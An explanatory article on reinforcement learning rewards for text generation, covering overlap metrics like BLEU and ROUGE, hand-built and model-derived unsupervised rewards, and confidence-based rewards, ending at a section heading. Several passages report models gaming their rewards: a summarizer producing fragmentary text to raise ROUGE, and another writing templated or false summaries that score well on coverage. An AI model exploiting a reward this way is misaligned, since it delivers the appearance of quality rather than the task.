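# Unsupervised intrinsic rewards for text generation

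## Training text generators with rewards, and why task metrics are sparse and biased

Text generators, such as translation systems, summarizers and chatbots, are neural networks that take an input and produce text one small piece at a time. Developers usually train them first on human-written examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which a program makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those that earned more. For most of the field's history, that reward came from people, either directly or through a text that a person had written. An unsupervised intrinsic reward needs no such labels because a program computes it from the generated text, the probabilities the model assigns, agreement among several of the model's outputs, or the model's evaluation of its own output. Interest in these rewards grew out of problems with the older ones.

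### Next-token training and its two faults

A generator works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given an input $x$ and the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is then a product over these steps, as Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, set out:

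$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Maximum-likelihood training changes the weights so that human-written outputs become probable. For a reference text $y^*$ it minimizes

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x)$$

Each term is the loss for one token. It is close to zero when the network gave the reference's next token a probability near one, and large when it gave that token almost none. Every token contributes a signal, and the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. This makes training straightforward, and it remains the usual first stage.

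Training a text generator to predict the next word of a reference text has two well-known faults. The first is that the model predicts each word from the reference's preceding words during training, but from its own preceding words in use. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) calls this gap exposure bias. One wrong word puts the model in a context unlike its training data, where the next word is likelier to be wrong too, so errors accumulate. One obvious fix is to feed the model some of its own words during training while keeping the reference as the target. Ranzato and colleagues point out that this can teach the model to make mistakes. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk", the next target is the reference's fifth word, so the model is trained to say "walk" again.

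The other fault is a mismatch between the training loss and the test. Developers score a finished translation or summary as a whole, with a metric that compares it to a reference, whereas the loss works token by token. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) adds that maximum likelihood doesn't rank wrong outputs against each other, because a near miss and gibberish are equally absent from the training data. Developers can't simply replace the loss with the metric, because the metrics count matching words and a count has no useful derivative.

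### Text generation as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gets around this because it needs only a number for each output. Uc-Cetina, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing*, give the general vocabulary, which fits text closely. The state is the input plus the text so far. The action is the next token. The policy $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$ is the same network as before, now seen as a chooser of actions, and the reward $r(x,y)$ scores the result. Training seeks the weights with the highest expected reward:

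$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Nobody can compute this expectation exactly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{40}$ ten-word outputs. So the program samples a few outputs and uses the policy gradient, which in its simplest form (an algorithm called REINFORCE) is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\Big]$$

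Training samples an output from the model, scores it, and subtracts a baseline $b$ from the score. If the result is positive, the update raises the probability of every token in that output; if negative, it lowers it. Ranzato and colleagues observe that this is almost the maximum-likelihood update, except that the model's own sampled word replaces the reference word, and the reward minus the baseline sets the size and direction of the change.

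The baseline reduces noise in the update without changing its average direction, and much of the difference between algorithms is in how they choose the baseline. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small regression to predict the reward. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used the score of the output the model produces by always choosing the most likely token, so a sample gains probability only if it scores higher than that output. Google's team drew 15 outputs for each sentence and used their mean reward as the baseline.

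Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek took up the idea of a group average in 2024, in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has since become a standard algorithm for training language models. For each input the current policy produces $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each output receives an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

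which all its tokens share. The update then maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

less a penalty described below. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares a token's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that produced it, and the clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from one on the strength of a single batch. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and one is right, earning 1 where the others earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes no learning signal at all.

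The penalty is there because a policy that chases a reward without restraint tends to stop producing normal text. The KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) charges the policy for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

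The constant $\beta$ sets the price. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI*, found versions of this device in work on program code, summaries, instruction-following and even melodies. The best possible policy under the penalty has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

An output with zero probability in the starting model keeps zero probability, and the reward reweights the other outputs. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy follows the reward, but it doesn't affect whether the reward favors good outputs.

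### BLEU, ROUGE and a teenager on a hill

The task rewards of the early systems were metrics of word overlap. BLEU, the standard metric for translation, counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4 it takes the precision $p_n$, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and combines the four in a geometric mean:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\big(1,\ e^{\,1 - \text{len}(y^*)/\text{len}(y)}\big)\cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

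The first factor is a brevity penalty, which stops a model from scoring well by producing only a few safe words. The basic form of ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, instead measures recall, the share of the reference's single words (ROUGE-1) or word pairs (ROUGE-2) that appear in the output. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

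*Exploring Supervised and Unsupervised Rewards in Machine Translation* (Ive, Wang and colleagues, 2021) includes an example small enough to score by hand. The English sentence is "the teen jumps the hill with his bicycle." The French reference is "ado saute sur la colline avec son vélo ." A system trained by maximum likelihood produced "adolescent saute sur la pente avec son vélo .", which wrongly translates "hill" as *pente*, meaning "slope".

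If the full stop counts as a word, seven of the output's nine words occur in the reference, as do five of its eight word pairs, three of its seven triples and one of its six four-word runs ("avec son vélo ."). The output and reference are the same length, so there is no brevity penalty, and the score is $(7/9 \cdot 5/8 \cdot 3/7 \cdot 1/6)^{1/4} \approx 0.43$, or 43 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

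The free but acceptable translation "un jeune franchit la colline à bicyclette ." translates "hill" correctly. It shares three single words and one pair with the reference, but no run of three or four words. The precisions for three- and four-word runs are therefore zero, which makes the product of the precisions zero, and BLEU too.

| Score against the reference (0–100) | "adolescent saute sur la pente avec son vélo ." (wrong) | The same with "colline" for "pente" (right) | "un jeune franchit la colline à bicyclette ." (right) |
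|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 43 | 86 | 0 |
| BLEU with add-one smoothing | 52 | 88 | 19 |
| GLEU | 53 | 87 | 13 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 78 | 89 | 33 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 63 | 88 | 13 |

Smoothing here adds one to the matched and total counts for n-grams of two or more words, so that their precision is never zero. Google's team devised the GLEU variant for single sentences. It pools all n-grams of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall.

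Correcting the one wrong word, as in the middle column, doubles the BLEU score. BLEU can therefore reward the right change among outputs that already resemble the reference, which is a reason not to dismiss these metrics. But the corrected sentence still scores only 86, losing 14 points because it uses "adolescent" where the reference has the everyday short form, "ado". A biased reward like this systematically scores some equally good outputs higher than others, here the ones that repeat the reference's words. In the last column, a correct translation scores below an incorrect one on every row. If the starting model gave these two sentences the same probability, the formula for the best policy, with BLEU rewards of 0.43 for the incorrect translation and 0 for the correct one and $\beta = 0.1$, makes the incorrect one about 75 times as probable after ideal training.

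Ive and colleagues call such metrics sparse as well as biased, and the word "sparse" covers several different complaints.

One form of sparsity concerns timing. The nine tokens of the hill sentence receive a single reward, after the last token. The policy gradient therefore weights "pente" and "vélo" equally, and only averaging over many samples can show which token was responsible for the score. A dense reward would score each token. Some systems approximate one with a critic, a second network that learns to predict the remaining reward from a partial text.

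BLEU is also a sparse reward. A weak policy hardly ever matches four consecutive words of the reference, so nearly all its samples score zero, with no indication of which was better. Smoothing raises the paraphrase's score from 0 to 19, and GLEU raises it to 13, but neither changes which of the two sentences scores higher. Smoothing BLEU therefore makes the reward less sparse but hardly less biased.

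The last problem is a shortage of references. A translation corpus typically has one human version of each sentence, though many good versions are possible. The image-captioning data that Ranzato and colleagues used has five captions per picture, and they scored each output by its best match among the five, which helps. More references would give credit to more paraphrases, but people have to write them. Unlike the timing of the reward and the zero scores, this shortage directly causes bias, because the generator is rewarded for staying close to the few wordings in the references.

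### What training on metrics did

Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time from a random start. Their own method, MIXER, starts with a model trained by maximum likelihood. It first applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three tokens of each sentence, keeping the maximum-likelihood loss for the earlier ones, then extends REINFORCE a few tokens at a time back to the beginning. With greedy generation, training on the reported metric raised BLEU on German-to-English translation from 17.74 to 20.73 and ROUGE-2 on headline writing from 13.01 to 16.22. But the headline model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the maximum-likelihood model's 8.16, while one trained on BLEU scored 9.32. Improving one metric could therefore lower the other, even though both count overlap with the same reference headlines.

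Google's team had far more data and also used human raters. They refined their English-to-French system with the GLEU reward, mixed with a small amount of the maximum-likelihood objective, and the BLEU score of an ensemble of eight models rose from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters, comparing translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, gave the system 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after. (Human translations got 4.82.) The team offered three possible reasons why the ratings did not improve: too few sentences, a BLEU gain too small for people to notice, or a metric that does not track quality. The experiment cannot distinguish among them. On English-to-German, the single models did not improve even on test-set BLEU, which fell from 24.67 to 24.60. The team left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data, and later researchers questioned whether translation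 models had learned much from metric rewards.

Paulus and colleagues found that training a summarizer on ROUGE alone raised its ROUGE score but made its summaries harder to read. They trained one model by maximum likelihood, one on ROUGE-L alone, and one on a mixture of the two. Five raters then scored each summary of 100 news articles from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance. The ROUGE-only model had the best ROUGE-1 score, 41.16 against 38.30 for maximum likelihood, but the worst readability, 4.18 against 6.76. Its relevance was also lower, at 6.32 against 7.14. One of its summaries, of a report on a Formula 1 race, trails off into "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." and has a ROUGE-1 score of 50, while the readable maximum-likelihood version has 41.58. Fragments like these add a few matching words and barely lower the score. The mixed model had a lower ROUGE-1 score than the ROUGE-only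 model (39.87) but the best ratings, 7.04 for readability and 7.45 for relevance. Its likelihood term kept the policy close to fluent text, much as the KL penalty does in later systems. The paper's abstract nevertheless highlights the ROUGE-only model's score of 41.16.

### From metrics to intrinsic rewards

Developers of general-purpose language models mostly stopped using overlap metrics as rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and its prediction becomes the reward. Franceschelli and Musolesi trace the method from early work on text continuation to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since about 2024, developers have also used language models as graders and added rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its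 tests. Current models have typically trained on some mixture of these rewards, which can still be sparse or biased. A checkable reward is hard to call biased, but it can be sparse because every attempt at a difficult problem may score zero. A reward model gives any text a graded score, but that score reflects the tastes of the people who supplied the comparisons.

Intrinsic rewards come from research on robots and game-playing programs. An agent in a maze with a reward only at the exit may wander for a very long time without receiving it. Researchers in the 2000s and 2010s therefore gave such agents a second reward that depended on the agent's own learning. They called this reward "intrinsic" and the task's own reward "extrinsic". In the best-known version, curiosity, the agent predicts what will happen next and gets a larger reward the worse its prediction is, which drives it into places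 it has not yet learned. Franceschelli and Musolesi suggest adding an intrinsic reward for long texts and music, where the task's reward comes only at the last step.

In text generation, "intrinsic reward" has come to mean any reward computed without labels from the generated text, the model's probabilities, agreement among its outputs or its own judgement. Some of these rewards favour predictability, the opposite of curiosity. A confidence reward is higher when the model's next-token probabilities are more concentrated, and an agreement reward is higher when an output's answer matches those of the model's other samples. These rewards also break an assumption of the textbook framework. As Uc-Cetina and colleagues describe it, the agent cannot modify the reward function and can only adapt its policy to it. When the reward is computed from the policy's current probabilities, every update to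 the policy also changes the reward.

A developer can use an intrinsic reward $r_{\text{int}}$ in place of the task reward or alongside it:

$$r = r_{\text{int}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{int}}$$

The intrinsic reward has to replace the task reward when no reference, answer or rater exists. The connection to the task then depends entirely on the design of the intrinsic reward and on what the starting model already does well. Adding the intrinsic reward to the task reward keeps a direct connection, and the weight $\lambda$ is meant to control how much the intrinsic reward counts. But under GRPO, when every sample in a group fails the task, the task rewards are all equal and only the intrinsic term varies. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels $\lambda$, so the intrinsic reward drives that update at full strength, however small $\lambda$ is.

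## Replacing the metric with unsupervised rewards in translation, summarisation and dialogue

Developers compare a summary with a human-written reference because they have no direct measure of whether the summary is readable and covers the article. If a program could score those properties from the article and the summary alone, the reward would no longer favor one writer's wording, and most outputs would earn a graded score instead of zero. Training could also use the much larger supply of text that nobody has translated or summarized. Early proponents of dropping the metric agreed on these advantages but replaced it with very different rewards.

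### Rewards built by hand

Dialogue was an obvious place to start, because a remark like "I don't want to go home tonight" has many good replies but a reference contains only one. Chatbots trained by maximum likelihood in the mid-2010s tended to answer "I don't know" to almost anything, because that reply is common in the training data and fits nearly every remark. Two of them talking to each other could repeat "See you later" indefinitely.

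Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, wrote three scores for a chatbot's turn $a$. The first is high when a dull answer is unlikely to follow:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{|s|}\log p(s \mid a)$$

Here $S$ is a handwritten list of eight dull replies, and $p$ is a chatbot trained by maximum likelihood, whose weights stay fixed. The second score, $r_2 = -\log\cos(h_i, h_{i+1})$, penalizes repetition by comparing the vectors that the network computes for two consecutive turns by the same speaker. The third score, for coherence, adds the log-probability of the turn given the conversation to the log-probability of the previous turn given this one, each divided by length. The total reward weights the first two scores by 0.25 each and coherence by 0.5. For training, two copies of the chatbot talked to each other, at first for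 two turns and later for up to five.

The simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average, compared with 3.40 for the model before this training and 2.68 for plain maximum likelihood. This is weak evidence of improvement, because a conversation counted as over when a speaker gave a dull reply or repeated itself, which is what the first two scores penalize. The human judgements are stronger evidence. Three judges per item preferred the new system in 72% of 200 simulated conversations and the older one in 12%. On single replies, they preferred the new system only slightly more often, by 40% to 36%. BLEU fell slightly, from 1.44 to 1.28, so choosing between the two systems by BLEU would have meant rejecting the one that people preferred.

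Most of the trained chatbot's odd habits follow from the reward formulas. It tended to end a turn with a question, which makes a dull answer less likely. It sometimes wandered off topic because the second score favours dissimilar turns, giving 0.11 to two consecutive turns with a cosine of 0.9 and 2.30 to two with a cosine of 0.1. Two speakers could also keep asking each other's name and age, since the repetition penalty compares only consecutive turns. Li and colleagues conceded that a manual reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects" of an ideal conversation, and wrote that real rewards from people would be better.

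Summaries are easier to specify because they can be checked against the article. *The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021) defines a good summary as brief, fluent and covering the main points. Its program blanks out every occurrence of the article's 15 most distinctive words, and a second network tries to fill the blanks using the candidate summary. The coverage score is the share of blanks it fills correctly, minus the share it fills correctly without a summary, which is about a third. This resembles reconstruction rewards, which score an output by how well a model can recover the input from it. The fluency score is the summary's log-probability under a language model tuned on news, rescaled to roughly 0 to 1. The total reward is five times the coverage score plus the fluency score, with a fixed limit on summary length.

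Coverage gives some credit for rewording, which ROUGE does not. Human-written summaries from the CNN/Daily Mail collection scored 0.392, while the first 46 words of the same articles, copied exactly, scored 0.315. (On a second collection, with shorter summaries, the opening words did slightly better than the human versions.)

Laban and colleagues froze both scoring networks during training, because networks trained alongside the summarizer might adapt to it and give bad text high scores. The summarizer still learned to repeat phrases, to hit the length limit mid-sentence, and to write every summary in the form "X talks with Y about the Z", filling in names from the article but often getting the facts wrong. The team added a rule against each of these behaviors. For example, a summary breaks the rule against templates if it has a word that appears in the same position in more than half of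 the last 100 summaries. Breaking a rule lowers the reward by 2 points, which is a large penalty because the finished system's average reward was about 2.65.

On CNN/Daily Mail, the system reached a ROUGE-1 score of 37.7 without training on any human summaries. The language model it started from scored 29.3, and the supervised systems of the time scored between 36.4 and 44.1. After further training on a tenth of the human summaries, the system scored 38.7, while the original language model scored 38.4 after training on all of them.

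But the summaries were not as good as their rewards suggested. They scored higher than the human-written summaries on both coverage (0.404 to 0.392) and fluency (0.627 to 0.612), with fewer words. When the paper's first author checked 200 of them without knowing which system had written them, 24% contradicted the article and 18% contained a badly constructed sentence. The rates were 11% and 7% for a supervised system that mostly copied whole passages, and 31% and 15% for one that copied less. A false sentence can still raise the coverage score, because it can contain the words needed to fill in the blanks.

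### A reward with no description of a good translation

Ive and colleagues, whose 2021 paper is the source of the teenager on the hill example, went further. Their unsupervised reward has no term for fluency, coverage or any other aspect of translation quality. They made two changes to the usual method, only one of which replaces the metric.

The first change was the algorithm. Soft actor-critic, a method from robotics, trains the policy (the actor) together with a critic, which here estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after choosing token $a$ in state $s$. It is "soft" because the objective includes a bonus for entropy:

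$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t + \alpha\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The entropy $H$ is high when the policy spreads its probability over many tokens and low when one token has nearly all of it. For a given critic $Q$, the optimal policy makes each token's probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. If two synonyms have values of 1.0 and 0.9, the optimal policy without the entropy bonus always picks the first, but with $\alpha = 0.1$ it picks the first about 2.7 times as often as the second. Ive and colleagues tried this algorithm with BLEU as the reward and found that it overfitted less to the training data and did better on text from other domains. Because they kept BLEU, this improvement did not come from replacing the metric.

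The other change was to the reward, which they adapted from *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), a paper about simulated robots. The program draws a number $z$ at the start of each episode and gives it to the policy as an input throughout. A second network, the discriminator, predicts $z$ from the states the robot visits. The robot gets a higher reward when the prediction is good, so it learns to behave recognizably differently for each number. With no other reward, a simulated two-legged runner learned to run forwards, run backwards, do flips and fall over. Falling over can score as well as running under this reward. Eysenbach and colleagues could accept this because their method has a second stage, which uses the real task reward to select the useful skill and train it further.

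In the translation version, the discriminator $q$ guesses $z$ from the context $x$ and the word $a$ that the policy has chosen, and the reward is

$$r = \log q(z \mid x, a) - \log p(z)$$

With four equally likely values of $z$, $p(z)$ is 0.25. If the discriminator gives the true value a probability of 0.5, the reward for the word is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If it gives 0.25, a uniform guess, the reward is 0. A perfect guess gives the maximum, $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, and a confidently wrong one gives a negative reward. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) explains that, in the robot version with $N$ skills, the reward runs from zero for a uniform guess to $\log N$ for a perfect one.

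The robot can earn this reward because it knows $z$ and can signal it through its behavior. In the translation system, $z$ is a random label on each word, so the word carries no information about it. On a freshly drawn label the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\big[\log q(z \mid x,a) - \log p(z)\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \le 0$$

A word's average reward cannot exceed zero, and it equals zero only where the discriminator has learned to assign equal probability to every value. If the discriminator assigns 0.5 to one value and a sixth to each of the other three, the word's reward is 0.69 a quarter of the time and −0.41 otherwise, which averages −0.13.

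The discriminator can beat chance only on labels it has already seen. Suppose a toy discriminator counts the labels that each word has had in a given context and adds one to every count. After a word has appeared once, the discriminator gives its label a probability of 2/5, so the reward for that same label is $\log(0.4/0.25) \approx 0.47$. After 100 appearances, the word's labels are spread almost evenly and the reward is close to zero. Rewarding previously seen labels therefore amounts to a novelty bonus. If the program instead draws a new label before computing the reward, the reward for a word seen once averages −0.05, a slight penalty. Neither reward depends on whether the word is a correct translation.

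The novelty reading fits a later description of the reward in *SURF* (Anuchitanukul and Ive, 2022), which shares an author with the earlier paper. *SURF* describes the earlier reward as a changing distribution over latent frequency classes, which promotes rarer words.

Something else has to keep the output a translation, and that is maximum likelihood. The instructions in ImperialNLP's *Multimodal simultaneous NMT*, the public code for the paper, begin with ordinary training on human translations and start soft actor-critic from the resulting model. The likelihood loss then stays in the objective during reinforcement learning:

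$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{MLE}}$$

Mixing the two losses was common practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning For Sequence to Sequence Models* (2018) lists examples from summarization, captioning, speech recognition and dialogue, but in the schedule it describes, the likelihood loss fades out until only the reward remains. A likelihood loss that stays to the end anchors the model to reference texts and needs one at every update. If the reward doesn't measure correctness, only the likelihood loss favours *colline* over *pente* for being the right word. The method is then closer to supervised translation training with a push towards less-used words than to unsupervised training.

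Ive and colleagues tested the unsupervised reward on Multi30K, a collection of some 30,000 image captions with translations. It trailed the baseline on most overall scores but improved many of the scores for ambiguous words. An ambiguous English word often has one common translation and one rarer one, and a model trained by maximum likelihood favours the common one. The results are roughly what one would expect from moving probability to the rarer option, which helps when the context calls for it and hurts elsewhere. The lower overall scores don't quite prove that the translations were worse, because overlap metrics penalise good synonyms, as Ive and colleagues themselves argue. Their human evaluation was too small to settle the question.

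### Scoring fluency and meaning against the source

A year later Anuchitanukul and Ive returned to a reward based on what makes a translation good. SURF ("semantic-level unsupervised reward function") has two components. Fluency $F$ is the average log-probability that a pretrained GPT model assigns to the output's tokens. Similarity $S$ is the cosine between the vectors of the German source sentence and the English output, which come from a multilingual network that gives sentences with similar meanings nearby vectors, whatever their language. Unlike BLEU, which rewards matching the exact words of a reference translation, $S$ scores "bicycle" and "bike" similarly.

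Both scores vary with the difficulty of the sentence, so the program rescales them. It computes each score for every partial output $y_{1:t}$, from the first word to the complete sentence, and for the full reference text. It then maps the lowest of these values to 0 and the highest to 1. The rescaled scores $\tilde F_t$ and $\tilde S_t$ give the partial output a value, and each word earns the change it makes:

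$$P_t = e^{\tilde F_t} + e^{\tilde S_t}, \qquad r_t = P_t - P_{t-1}$$

If both scores stand at 0.5 and the next word raises fluency to 0.7, the value rises from 3.30 to 3.66 and the word earns about 0.37. A word that makes the sentence worse gets a negative reward at once. Added up over the sentence, the intermediate values cancel and leave the final value minus the initial one, so the differences spread a sentence-level score over the words without adding to it. (A theorem on reward differences gives conditions under which this leaves the best policy unchanged.)

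Only SURF's two raw scores are unsupervised. The rescaling needs the reference text, and so does the critic, which takes the reference as input instead of the source. The policy is first trained by maximum likelihood on about 13 million subtitle pairs. Anuchitanukul and Ive keep the likelihood loss during reinforcement learning, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent collapse. SURF therefore removes the reward's bias towards the reference's words, but it offers no way to train on untranslated sentences.

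The experiments compared SURF with a BLEU reward in four versions of actor-critic training. The critic estimated the value of either every possible next word or the text so far. Several copies of the policy learned either in step or by taking turns to update a shared model. All models trained on German-to-English subtitles. The table shows their BLEU scores on held-out subtitles and on TED talks, a different kind of text.

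| Training | Subtitles, BLEU reward | Subtitles, SURF | TED talks, BLEU reward | TED talks, SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word values, in step | 34.6 | 35.2 | 32.4 | 33.1 |
| Word values, taking turns | 35.0 | 35.5 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Text values, in step | 32.9 | 33.4 | 29.4 | 30.2 |
| Text values, taking turns | 28.3 | 35.8 | 22.2 | 32.8 |

Maximum likelihood alone scored 33.3 on subtitles and 27.3 on TED talks. SURF beat the BLEU reward in every comparison, even though the models were scored on BLEU itself. In three of the four versions, the margin was between 0.5 and 0.8 points. The large gain on TED talks came mostly from reinforcement learning itself, since the best BLEU-trained model was already 5.5 points above maximum likelihood and SURF added another 0.8. In the fourth version, shown in the last row, the BLEU reward made the model much worse than its starting point, while SURF did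 not. Anuchitanukul and Ive attribute this to the sparsity of BLEU, which is plausible, but the experiment changed both the content and the density of the reward.

That failed model had the lowest BLEU on TED talks, 22.2, but the highest fluency score of any system in the study. Anuchitanukul and Ive attribute the high fluency to wordy outputs that repeat the same meaning, which are easy for a language model to predict. A fluency reward without the similarity term would have favored this model.

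In the human evaluation Ive, who speaks both languages, ranked the outputs of three systems for 50 sentences from each test set. On TED talks the SURF model scored 0.60, the BLEU-trained model 0.48 and maximum likelihood 0.06, on a scale that reflects how often a system ranked at least level with the others. On subtitles the scores were 0.20, 0.08 and 0.10, but there the SURF and BLEU models also used different training algorithms. In one of the paper's examples, the SURF model gets two clauses wrong in a translation that the paper judges the most fluent and adequate of the three. In the German source, a custom "is rooted in" the mythological past, and people in certain longhouses speak six or seven languages because of intermarriage. The SURF model's version has "all this rambling in the mythological past" and languages "based on the basic language", while the BLEU-trained model leaves both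 parts out. The SURF translation still resembles the source in length and subject, and a cosine between sentence vectors may not reflect the errors.

### Recovering a reward from the trained model

Hao, Liu and Mou (2022), in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, used neither hand-built scores nor reference texts in the reinforcement learning stage. They proposed that a model trained by maximum likelihood already contains a reward function, which can be extracted algebraically.

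Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score $f(s,a)$, called a logit, for each token $a$ that could follow the text so far, $s$. The probabilities are proportional to $e^{f(s,a)}$. Hao and colleagues assume that the human writers behind the training data chose words in the same way, with probability proportional to $e^{q(s,a)}$, where $q(s,a)$ is the total reward that a word leads to. Under that assumption maximum-likelihood training is a method for estimating $q$, and the logits are the estimates. Total reward and step reward have a standard relation, the Bellman equation: the value of a word is its immediate reward plus the value of the best word that can follow. Subtraction gives the immediate reward:

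$$r(s,a) = f(s,a) - \max_{a'} f(s + a,\ a')$$

where $s+a$ is the text with the new word attached. At the last token nothing follows, and the reward is just $f(s,a)$. The program can compute this for any output, word by word, from a frozen copy of the model.

It is worth adding up these rewards over a whole text $y_1, \dots, y_T$, with $s_t$ for the text before $y_t$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, y_t) = f(s_1, y_1) - \sum_{t=2}^{T}\Big(\max_{a} f(s_t, a) - f(s_t, y_t)\Big)$$

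Each term in the last sum is the gap between the model's most likely token and the token in the text, so it can't be negative. The total is highest when the first token is the most likely one and every later gap is zero. That text is the starting model's greedy output, which it produces by always choosing the most likely token. A policy that maximized this reward perfectly would therefore learn to produce text the starting model could already produce, and would gain no new knowledge.

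The reward nevertheless improved results in experiments. For dialogue, Hao and colleagues trained T5-Base on 60,000 exchanges from one collection, extracted the reward, and used it for reinforcement learning on a million remarks from film subtitles, without the replies. BLEU over single words and word pairs rose from 8.96 to 11.02. Self-training, in which the model learns from its own outputs, reached 9.10 on the same remarks, and a reward from a network that predicts BLEU reached 10.34. Supervised training with the real subtitle replies lowered the score to 8.75, probably because those replies are noisy, so the model's own reward was more useful here than a million human-written references. The gain on paraphrasing questions was small, from 23.27 to 23.78 on a variant of BLEU that penalizes copying the input.

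The reward's optimum can't explain the dialogue gain, because the test used greedy outputs and the starting model's greedy outputs are already optimal under the reward. The gain must come from what happens during training. The policy may generalize from a million new remarks in ways that help on the test set before it gets near the optimum. Longer replies could also contribute, since they lose less to BLEU's brevity penalty. In one of the paper's examples, the other methods answer "I see." and the new model answers "I see. I'll have to discuss it with my manager."

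Hao and colleagues also ran the best-controlled test available of the effect of reward density. They trained one model with a reward for each word as it was generated, and another with zero reward for every word except the last, which received the sum. Any given text had the same total reward in both cases, so the two models had the same objective.

| Reward | Dialogue (BLEU, words and pairs) | Paraphrase (BLEU with copying penalty) |
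|---|---|---|
| Extracted from the model, at the end | 9.75 | 23.63 |
| Extracted from the model, step by step | 11.02 | 23.78 |
| Predicted BLEU, at the end | 9.45 | 23.27 |
| Predicted BLEU, step by step | 10.34 | 23.27 |

For dialogue, when the reward was given mattered more than which reward was used. Giving the extracted reward at every word instead of only at the last gained 1.27 points. Replacing predicted BLEU with the extracted reward gained 0.30 points when both were given at the end and 0.68 when both were given at every word. For paraphrases, the timing hardly mattered. Much of the benefit of a dense unsupervised reward may therefore be available from any reward that a program can divide among the words, including a metric.

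The method's stability depended on which copy of the policy generated the training outputs. Hao and colleagues sampled from an older copy, which they refreshed every 5,000 updates. When they sampled from the current policy instead, as basic REINFORCE does, training failed even though the reward was the same. Within 1,000 updates, most of the chatbot's replies ended with "I'll have to think about it", including replies to messages about a shipment and a girlfriend. Once the policy favored that phrase, it sampled fewer alternatives, so training had fewer chances to reinforce them.

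## Using the model's own confidence or agreement as the only reward

What matters in a solution to a mathematics problem is whether the final answer is right, and scores for fluency and coverage do little to measure that. Checking the answer normally requires a known correct one, and checking a program requires tests. In April and May 2025, several teams reported that language models could improve at such problems without either, using only their own probabilities or the agreement among their own answers as the reward.

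One reason to train with only an intrinsic reward is that it needs just the questions, which are plentiful. Labels are harder to get because experts have to write the solutions and tests, and better models need harder problems to learn from. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, add that reliable answers become increasingly hard to get as models reach or pass human experts in a field.

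The reward also has to favour right answers over wrong ones, and there is some reason to think it does. A pretrained model tends to be less confident on unfamiliar or difficult problems. Wrong answers also tend to vary, since there are many ways to make a mistake, while correct solutions all reach the same answer. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, found on three datasets that confidence correlated with accuracy, more strongly in the last part of a response than in the first. Confidence in the tokens of the final answer alone was a poor guide to accuracy, perhaps because a model that has written out a faulty derivation assigns high probability to the number it leads to.

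### Confidence rewards

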